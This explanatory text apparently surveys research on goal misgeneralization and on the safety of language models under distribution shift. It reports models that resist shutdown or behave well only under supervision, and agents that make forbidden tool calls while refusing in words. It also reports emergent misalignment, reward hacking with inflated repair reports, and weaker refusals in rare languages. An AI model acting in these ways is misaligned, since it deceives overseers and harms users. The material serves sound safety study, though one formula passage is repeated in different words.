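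One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent in a simulated 3D world. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner program that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then substituted a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still got around obstacles, but it followed the new partner and kept receiving penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

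The two axes give four combinations.

| | Goal kept | Goal lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability kept** | A language model that has seen sums with two unknowns asks for all three missing values in a sum with three | The agent skilfully follows a partner that leads it to the wrong spheres |
| **Ability lost** | A robot still has the right reward function, but its planner cannot find a good route in new surroundings | The agent with the inverted view gets stuck and pursues no recognisable goal |

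Competent failure is generally more dangerous than incompetent failure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an incompetent agent only causes accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states. In the sphere world, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the bad partner scored well below zero. A more capable system might also hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik concluded that it may sometimes be better for a system to become totally confused in a new situation than to competently pursue the wrong goal.

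A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a system acts competently in a fraction c of new situations, and that in a fraction q of those it pursues the intended goal. Let G be the good it does then, H the harm it does when it competently pursues a wrong goal, and zero the value of incompetent behaviour. The expected value per situation is

c[qG − (1 − q)H].

Suppose the expected value of a system is c(qG − (1 − q)H), where c is its competence, q is the chance that it pursues the right goal, G is the benefit if it does, and H is the harm if it doesn't. If q is 0.9, G is 1 and H is 20, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the expected value from −0.55 to −0.99. If H is only 5, the term in brackets is +0.4, so more competence helps. The formula counts incompetence as zero, which leaves out the harm it can do. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian can kill someone without having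 a wrong goal. The danger of a competent failure also depends on what the wrong goal is.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses agents that plan by using one learned model to predict the results of their actions and another to evaluate those results. A better predictive model should reduce failures of ability. But if the evaluation model is systematically biased, better predictions also help the agent pursue the wrong goal. Greater capability then doesn't make the agent safer, even if it improves performance on many unfamiliar tasks.

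### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. Their main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

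During testing, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. The reward during training had been correct, since the agent earned points only for reaching the coin. But going right had always led to the coin, and was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin itself.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an agent trained on CoinRun collected the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected 59.13% of coins in the test for goal misgeneralization. This is weak evidence that it was pursuing them, because a baseline agent collected 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding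 monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned to pursue. During training, one part of the system chose actions and another, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

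They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. The agent had learned to handle new obstacles from 100,000 different levels, but it could not learn to seek the coin from them while the coin was always in the same place. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

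Adding a little variety to training does not always prevent a system from learning the wrong goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Heading there remained useful because the cheese, unlike the randomised coins, always stayed in the same part of the maze. Someone also has to think of varying the right feature. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that nobody can list them all beforehand.

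### Why one score cannot separate the two failures

Accuracy on out-of-distribution data does not show why a system failed. Suppose two agents each collect 55% of the coins in levels where the coins are in new places. One looks for coins but often gets stuck. The other always reaches the end of the level and picks up only the coins in its way.

| Invented results | Looks for coins, often gets stuck | Runs to the right |
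|---|---|---|
| Coins collected | 55% | 55% |
| Levels in which the agent dies or gets stuck | 45% | 0% |
| Coins touched when they are invisible | 20% | 55% |

The top row alone gives no reason to treat the agents differently, and neither would effective robustness, which is calculated from the same kind of score. The other rows suggest that one agent needs to get better at the game and the other needs training in which the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues likewise measured two failure rates, counting deaths and stuck agents in levels like those in training, and missed coins in levels where the coin had moved.

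They also proposed a formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path averaged over agents that pursue various goals, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over "devices", which react to their inputs by fixed rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low but its behaviour still looks goal-directed, meaning that p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

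The researchers tried it on scripted paths through a small grid world. In the table, a lower number means an explanation fits the path better.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

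The top two paths look equally goal-directed and differ only in reward. The bottom two both fail, but comparing the probabilities distinguishes them. The comparison is feasible because the grid world has few possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to say in advance which goals to consider.

### Training data that fit both goals

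Even a system that fits its training data perfectly can learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight on its cost, number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice's true weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant happens to learn +1, −5 and +2. The top three rows show one training example, and the bottom two show an invented later choice.

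| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| *Later:* cost 5, non-stop, day | −5 | 5 |
| *Later:* cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight that Alice chose, because avoiding stops outweighs everything else. Later, when both flights are non-stop, the assistant books an expensive night flight, although Alice would have taken the cheap daytime one. More examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. To reveal it, Alice would have to choose between flights that differ only in cost or time of day.

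The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem in 1955. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines Goodman's invented word "grue" as describing any object that is green and observed before a certain future time, or blue and not observed before then. The emeralds seen so far support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first seen after that time.

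Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the idea to AI safety. They define "saferous" as safe while a condition E holds and dangerous otherwise, where E is any condition that holds throughout training but not in later use. Developers who train a system on safe responses have also trained it on saferous ones, and they cannot tell from the examples which it has learned. If E is human supervision, for example, a system that behaves well only under supervision would pass every supervised test. Ebtekar and colleagues add that most jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a language model's safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

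Suppose a rule assigns one of 19 numbers to each of 19 inputs, and a learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Each of the other 16 inputs could give any of the 19 numbers, so 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. For any unseen input, the same number of those rules give each possible answer. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, but a fairly short cubic formula fits the same three examples and gives 9. A learner can prefer one answer only through an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some rules over others that does not come from the data.

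The grue argument alone does not show that goals are especially fragile, because it applies equally to skills. The training data would also fit a skill of jumping over gaps while E holds and falling into them otherwise, yet the CoinRun agent continued to jump over gaps. A learner that favours simple rules will usually reject such an arbitrary exception. The greater practical danger is a wrong goal that is at least as simple as the intended one, as moving right apparently was. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports Goodman's pessimistic conclusion that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify things. A neural network does not share that history, so the rule it learns may not be the one its designers intended.

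A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its training data distinguish that goal from the right one. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent earned a point for each apple, lost one when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around. When these agents were run for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. In training they had earned points for apples and never for shields, which was enough information to tell the goals apart, but valuing shields had barely lowered their scores. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained in episodes of 200.

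### Whether abilities generalize further than alignment

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that abilities generalize better than goals and that this gap will become dangerous. Soares expects some future system to become highly skilled in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, and its alignment to fail at the same time. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

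Soares argues that almost any kind of training pushes a system towards general ability, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. In his view, nothing pushes the system's goals towards its designers' goals with similar strength, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. A capable system would also have reasons to resist some of its safety training, because it can't achieve most goals if someone shuts it down.

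Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, partly by making them enjoy food and sex. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their overriding goal.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a later post written at the AI company Goodfire, adds that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. If it relies on this in calculations for a bridge, they will go wrong, and it can trace and fix the error. Suppose instead that training meant to make a model kind has also made it want people to depend on it. No calculation fails as a result, and although the model might notice this desire, whether it tries to change it depends on its other desires.

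Critics doubt both the analogy between evolution and AI development and the conclusion drawn from it. One commenter on Soares's post observed that AI development resembles evolution only in some ways, and asked whether raising a child also counted as developing an intelligence. Another pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI systems learn a model of the world and a measure of what is good separately, which should help their goals generalize. Developers can also anticipate problems and change the training, as Soares accepts.

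*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) defends the opposite claim. It argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, and notes that the reward models used to score an AI system's outputs are often much smaller and easier to train than the system itself. This is a good reason to expect systems to be able to recognise what people want, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on it. In the evolution example, people who understand genetic fitness are not thereby motivated to maximise it.

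A system that judges outcomes well is still valuable if people use it to supervise another system. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, explains part of the disagreement by how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes, though its author remains mostly pessimistic. If supervisors keep correcting a system as it meets new situations, its goals get some of the feedback that its abilities get from the world. Soares's argument is stronger if the system acts alone for long periods.

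### What experiments can measure

Ren and colleagues would object that distinctions like this one are worth little until someone measures them. The debate over the sharp left turn rests mostly on the kind of argument and intuition they distrust. In his post, Soares says in advance that a model answering moral questions well would be little evidence against the claim. He also concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared.

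The underlying distinction between ability and goal has better support. In CoinRun, researchers moved the coin, kept the rest of the game the same, measured the two kinds of failure separately, and found a way to reduce one of them. This is the kind of evidence Ren and colleagues ask for, and it shows that a system's skills can carry over to a new situation when its goal does not.

These examples do not show how common the failure is, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of theirs to produce it. They call for estimates of what share of the features held fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when varied, and for research on how the problem changes with scale. Finding out whether it follows general capability would also require measurements across many models. Small games do not test the claim about far more capable systems. CoinRun offers some evidence for each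 side, since the agent's skills at first generalized further than its goal, but adding a little of the right variety to training largely corrected the goal. Language models provide another kind of evidence, including emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader misconduct.

### When the distinction blurs

It is harder to separate ability from goal in an image classifier. Shah and colleagues discuss one deliberately trained on pictures of wolves with snow and huskies without snow, which learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow. One can describe it as having the wrong goal, detecting snow, or as lacking the ability to recognise wolves. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* disagreed about a similar case. One said that a classifier's mistake could only be a failure of ability because a classifier does not optimise anything. Another asked why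 it was not a failure of goal if the goal was to classify pandas accurately.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training or a change of prompt would get it to do the task well. By this test, the Waterbirds networks that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired by retraining the last layer had the ability but used the wrong cue, while their networks that had learned to read a digit, and little about the vehicle below it, lacked the ability. Errors that look the same from outside can therefore be classified differently, and some will be borderline because "a little further training" is a matter of degree. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

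The same difficulty affects agents. Langosco and colleagues note that the CoinRun agent might not recognise a coin in an unusual place, which sounds like a failure of perception. *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program whose programmers want it to win. If it wins more often, it is both more capable and closer to doing what they intend. Someone who sees only the program's moves could attribute a loss to poor planning or to a goal slightly different from winning. An observer who assumes that an agent plans perfectly will read each of its mistakes as evidence of a different goal. Experiments with prompts or further training can help distinguish poor planning from a different goal.

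Plaut argues that researchers should mostly ask whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, since nobody can observe an agent's true goal directly and the concept of a true goal may not be coherent. This makes safety easier to test, though Plaut still sees a significant difference between a system that tries to be safe and fails and one that does not try. The difference matters most for systems that plan. A classifier that has wrongly learned to detect snow will not act to make snow more common, so it is no more dangerous than other classifiers with the same errors, even if its fault is described as a wrong goal. For an agent that can choose among many ways of reaching a goal, whether it has the wrong goal or fails at the right one affects whether making it more capable will reduce or increase the harm.

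## How the safety training of language models holds up in new situations

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to give honest, careful answers. Most of their training examples are short text exchanges, largely in English. A model can behave well on such examples and still behave badly elsewhere, much as the CoinRun agent reached the coin reliably until researchers moved it.

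Distribution shift may worsen a model's conduct as well as its accuracy, which earlier sections covered. Researchers usually measure conduct by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. They also need to measure the share of harmless requests it refuses, to catch models that refuse everything.

A chat model encounters a distribution shift when a user writes in a language that its safety training barely covered, when a conversation runs much longer than the training examples, or when a company gives it tools that let it take actions as well as write text. The conditions of real use may also differ from those of the tests it passed.

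### Languages with little training data

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Share of the web archive | Languages | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
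| Above 1% | 10, including English and Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 7, including Arabic and Hindi | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | 6, including Swahili and Khmer | 43.9% |

In the six rarest languages, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. They refused only 9.8% of harmless ones, so they had not started refusing at random. Gemma-2-9B held up best, with its refusal rate for harmful requests falling from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%.

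A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but does not refuse. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues averaged the models' internal activity over harmful requests in the ten common languages, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and used the difference as a direction v. They then scored the harmfulness of each new request x as s(x) = h(x)·v, where h(x) is the model's internal activity for that request. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the models' internal activity contained information about harmfulness.

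But harmful requests in rare languages had lower scores overall. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. Harmful requests score about 8 in English and 4.5 in Khmer, while harmless ones score about 2 and 1. The model would then fail to refuse harmful requests in Khmer, even though they still score well above harmless ones. A threshold of 3 would work in both languages.

Aziz and colleagues used this idea to develop a remedy. They trained a small classifier on the common languages, adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the new language, and used its output to strengthen or weaken the harmfulness signal while the model generated its answer. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 points in the untreated models to 54.5. An existing method given the same examples reached 33.6, no better than the untreated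 models.

Other results also indicate that safety training in English does not automatically carry over to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in four African languages mostly produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal found in English. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), safety training transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of safety training, cut harmful output by about 45% in common languages but only 20% in rare ones.

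The three models in the 23-language test date from 2024 and have fewer than ten billion parameters, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Counting refusals also does not measure whether the answers in rare languages were good enough to do harm.

### Longer conversations

A model's safety declines during a conversation only if the chance that each answer is unsafe rises as the conversation goes on. Even if that chance stays constant, longer conversations are more likely to contain an unsafe answer. For example, if every answer had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 26% of 30-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe answer.

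*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tests for such a decline by keeping the user's harmful aim fixed and judging every answer. The share of safe answers fell as conversations continued, even in models that did well on the first turn. Growing pressure from the user cannot be the whole cause, because safety sometimes fell while the measured pressure stayed level and the user's messages became less harmful. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "safety drift" and warns that tests of single answers miss it.

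Long conversations can also go wrong when the user means no harm. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations in which users become increasingly distressed and some also hold delusional beliefs. While distress was mild, the odds that a model would intervene were 1.62 times as high for delusional users as for the others. A model that intervened half the time with other users would therefore intervene 62% of the time with delusional users. The pattern changed as distress grew, and it varied by model. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more with delusional users, while OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B intervened less, even though these users arguably needed it more.

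Safety training on whole conversations helps. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained models with three billion parameters, which handle both images and text, this way. On a benchmark from outside the project, their safety index rose from 0.50 to 0.81, and attacks succeeded less often at every conversation length.

### Acting with tools

An agent can do harm through a tool while its text remains polite and cautious. Qi, Li and colleagues add in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that agents work in many steps, so a small early error can lead to a consequential action.

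In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and education. They sent each model improper requests and recorded whether it attempted any forbidden tool call. They also varied the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The table shows the share of runs without a forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Reminder to check authorisation | Encouragement to use tools |
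|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Sometimes a model refused in words after it had attempted a forbidden tool call, so anyone who read only the final message would have counted the run as safe. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, and in 211 of them (79%) it had attempted such a call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

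Claude's lead is smaller than it looks because it used no tools in 74% of runs under neutral instructions, which is safe but unhelpful if it also happens with proper requests. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of cases. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar cause, since it made fewer calls when told to make more. Five of the seven improper requests in each field also used some manipulative framing, so these rates come from harder conditions than ordinary use.

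Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the same gap in a way that takes account of how often a model refuses in chat. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, with and without tools, and calculated

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat).

| Model | Parameters | Refused in chat | Divergence |
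|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 7 billion | 66.7% | 9.8% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 76.0% | 22.9% |

Qwen3 refused three quarters of the requests in chat, but when it had tools, it carried out about half of the requests it had refused. Command R's figure is again low mostly because it rarely acted. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions of the requests used with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the different wording may explain part of the divergence.

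A safety reminder in the system prompt narrowed the gap in every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. Gupta and colleagues also found that, in four of the five models, an internal signal linked to refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring this signal stopped 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text sometimes also reduces its harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. Three combinations of model and training recipe made fewer harmful calls and still made the harmless ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the same training also reduced harmless calls, to 80.7%.

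### Test conditions and real use

Developers often test a model without the instructions it will have in a product. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Testing the model without that prompt would therefore underestimate the product's safety. A customer's instructions can also make a model less safe. If a company tested GPT-5.2 with a reminder to check authorisation and then deployed it with instructions that encouraged tool use, the share of runs without a forbidden call could fall from 73% to 16%.

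A model's behavior may also depend on the interface through which people use it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares models in the ChatGPT interface with the same models accessed through the API. One rater noted that GPT-5 calmed a user's delusional impulses in the API version, while another felt that the chat version was reinforcing the delusion. Individual comments can't show how often this happens, but they are a reason to test the product that people use.

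A model might also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. Experiments that change only prompts and interfaces do not settle whether this happens. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs with and without silent monitoring, and the share of safe runs differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, but the models could not detect the monitoring. They could notice when forbidden calls were blocked, and blocking did not detectably reduce their attempts, though that comparison could have missed an effect smaller than about ten percentage points.

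### Emergent misalignment

Training a finished model further, called fine-tuning, can also make it behave badly in situations unlike its new training data. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them.

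They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that 20% of answers to the eight main questions were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose those eight after seeing interesting results on them. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance.

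Two control datasets show which part of the training matters.

| Fine-tuning data | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Flawed code, without warning | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Sound code | No |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | No |

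The comparison with secure code rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause. The flaws alone cannot be the cause either, because the educational data contain the same flawed code as the insecure data. The two datasets differ in that the assistant harms a user who trusts it in the insecure data, while it does what the user asked in the educational data.

Later experiments extended the finding beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, as measured on 44 test prompts, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when it was trained with numerical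 rewards for wrong answers. Such rewards contain much less information than written examples, so the model was not simply copying an ill-intentioned author.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation concerns characters, or personas, that a model learned from its original training text. A model can reduce its training loss on the flawed code either by learning a narrow rule about code or by behaving more like a character who would write such code. If it behaves more like the character, it also takes on many of the character's other habits.

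Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one. The most influential feature responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

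Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These interventions are good evidence that the features affect conduct, but they do not show that misaligned conduct can arise only through a persona.

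Schreiber and Goldstein put more weight on the length of training. In one of their runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before misalignment appeared. Across the seven runs that became misaligned on code, stopping before that point preserved 93% of task performance on average. They describe the misalignment as an avoidable result of overtraining. That fits their results on code much better than their results on reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared after about 39% of the training and they could never avoid it while keeping 90% of task performance. Bad medical advice is also close to what their test measures, so some of that misalignment is not a surprising generalisation.

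The state of the model before fine-tuning matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity on particular questions to partly predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to those questions would be. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out tendencies a model already has.

### Remedies and what they leave behind

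Emergent misalignment initially looked easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs held when a question resembled the harmful training data. They asked the same unrelated questions but made them look more like that data, for example by telling the model to format its answer as Python.

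| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With cues from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Flawed code for educational purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in harmless data mostly hid the misalignment, while training on harmless data afterwards removed nearly all of it. The bottom row also qualifies one of the original control results, because the educational data did cause some misalignment when the question had a similar educational framing. A developer who does not know which training examples were harmful would have trouble guessing which cues to test.

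That caution applies to *Activation Oracles* (2025), which describes six models fine-tuned on a mix of narrow bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%, and the paper attributes this result to the chat data. Internal measurements may reveal more than ordinary questions. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

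Inoculation prompting is another remedy. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating is allowed on this task, so the model is less likely to learn a bad character. Anthropic reported that the method cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own training. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could become a cue for misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the effect further in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4% to 3.1%.

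Other remedies have had partial success or none. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity towards honesty lowered its misalignment rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on specially written documents did not protect models from misalignment caused by cheating on tasks. Training a model to answer consistently, however a request is worded, can make its answers harder to correct if they are already bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies this in models that had first learned to give risky financial advice.

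In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agent tasks. (This does not mean that the models misbehaved in 70% of those tasks.) Because the training worked in situations like its own examples, a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was solved.

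### Reward models under shift

The models MacDiarmid and colleagues studied had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Distribution shift can make the scores less reliable, which makes reward hacking easier.

People cannot judge every answer that a chat model writes during training. Developers therefore ask people to compare a limited number of answers and train a separate reward model, r, to predict their choices. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

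P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The chat model then learns to write answers with higher r. Its answers become less and less like those that people compared, so the reward model has to score out-of-distribution data. Training causes this shift, much as the simulated news recommender changed its own users.

The resulting errors do not average out, because training reinforces high-scoring answers whether the score reflects quality or error. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0. If quality has standard deviation 1 and the error has standard deviation σ, an answer with score r has an expected quality of r/(1 + σ²).

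| | Familiar answers, σ = 0.5 | Unfamiliar answers, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected quality of an answer that scores 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of answers that score above 3 | 0.4% | 9.0% |

Unfamiliar answers are about 25 times as likely to score above 3, and their high scores are much less reliable signs of quality. A chat model optimised for high scores will therefore tend to move towards the answers that the reward model judges least accurately. Developers commonly penalise the chat model for moving too far from where it started, which limits both the shift and what the model can learn. They can also collect new human comparisons as its answers change.

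Even a perfectly accurate score would not be enough if it left out some of the rules. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained agents based on Qwen3.5-4B on tasks that they could complete within the rules but where breaking a rule earned more reward. In one task, agents could do more work by making more paid requests than they were allowed, and training increased both the real work done and the number of violations. In another, the reward depended on a report about a software repair, and the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repair got worse. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks had such a conflict between reward and rules, violations that increased the reward reached 97.9% on one task after 128 updates.

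Shen's remedy was to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward whenever an agent broke a rule. If V_s is the best reward available by breaking a rule and V_c the best available without doing so, obedience pays when

λ > V_s − V_c.

Agents trained with the penalty on the resource tasks also behaved better on 32 unfamiliar tasks whose requirements changed during the work. They finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on task reward alone. Both groups completed all the work, so the safety gain came at equal capability and counts as differential progress. However, the result comes from only one small model, and a program could check every rule in these tasks, which is rarely possible with rules such as "be honest".

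### Whether more capable models do better

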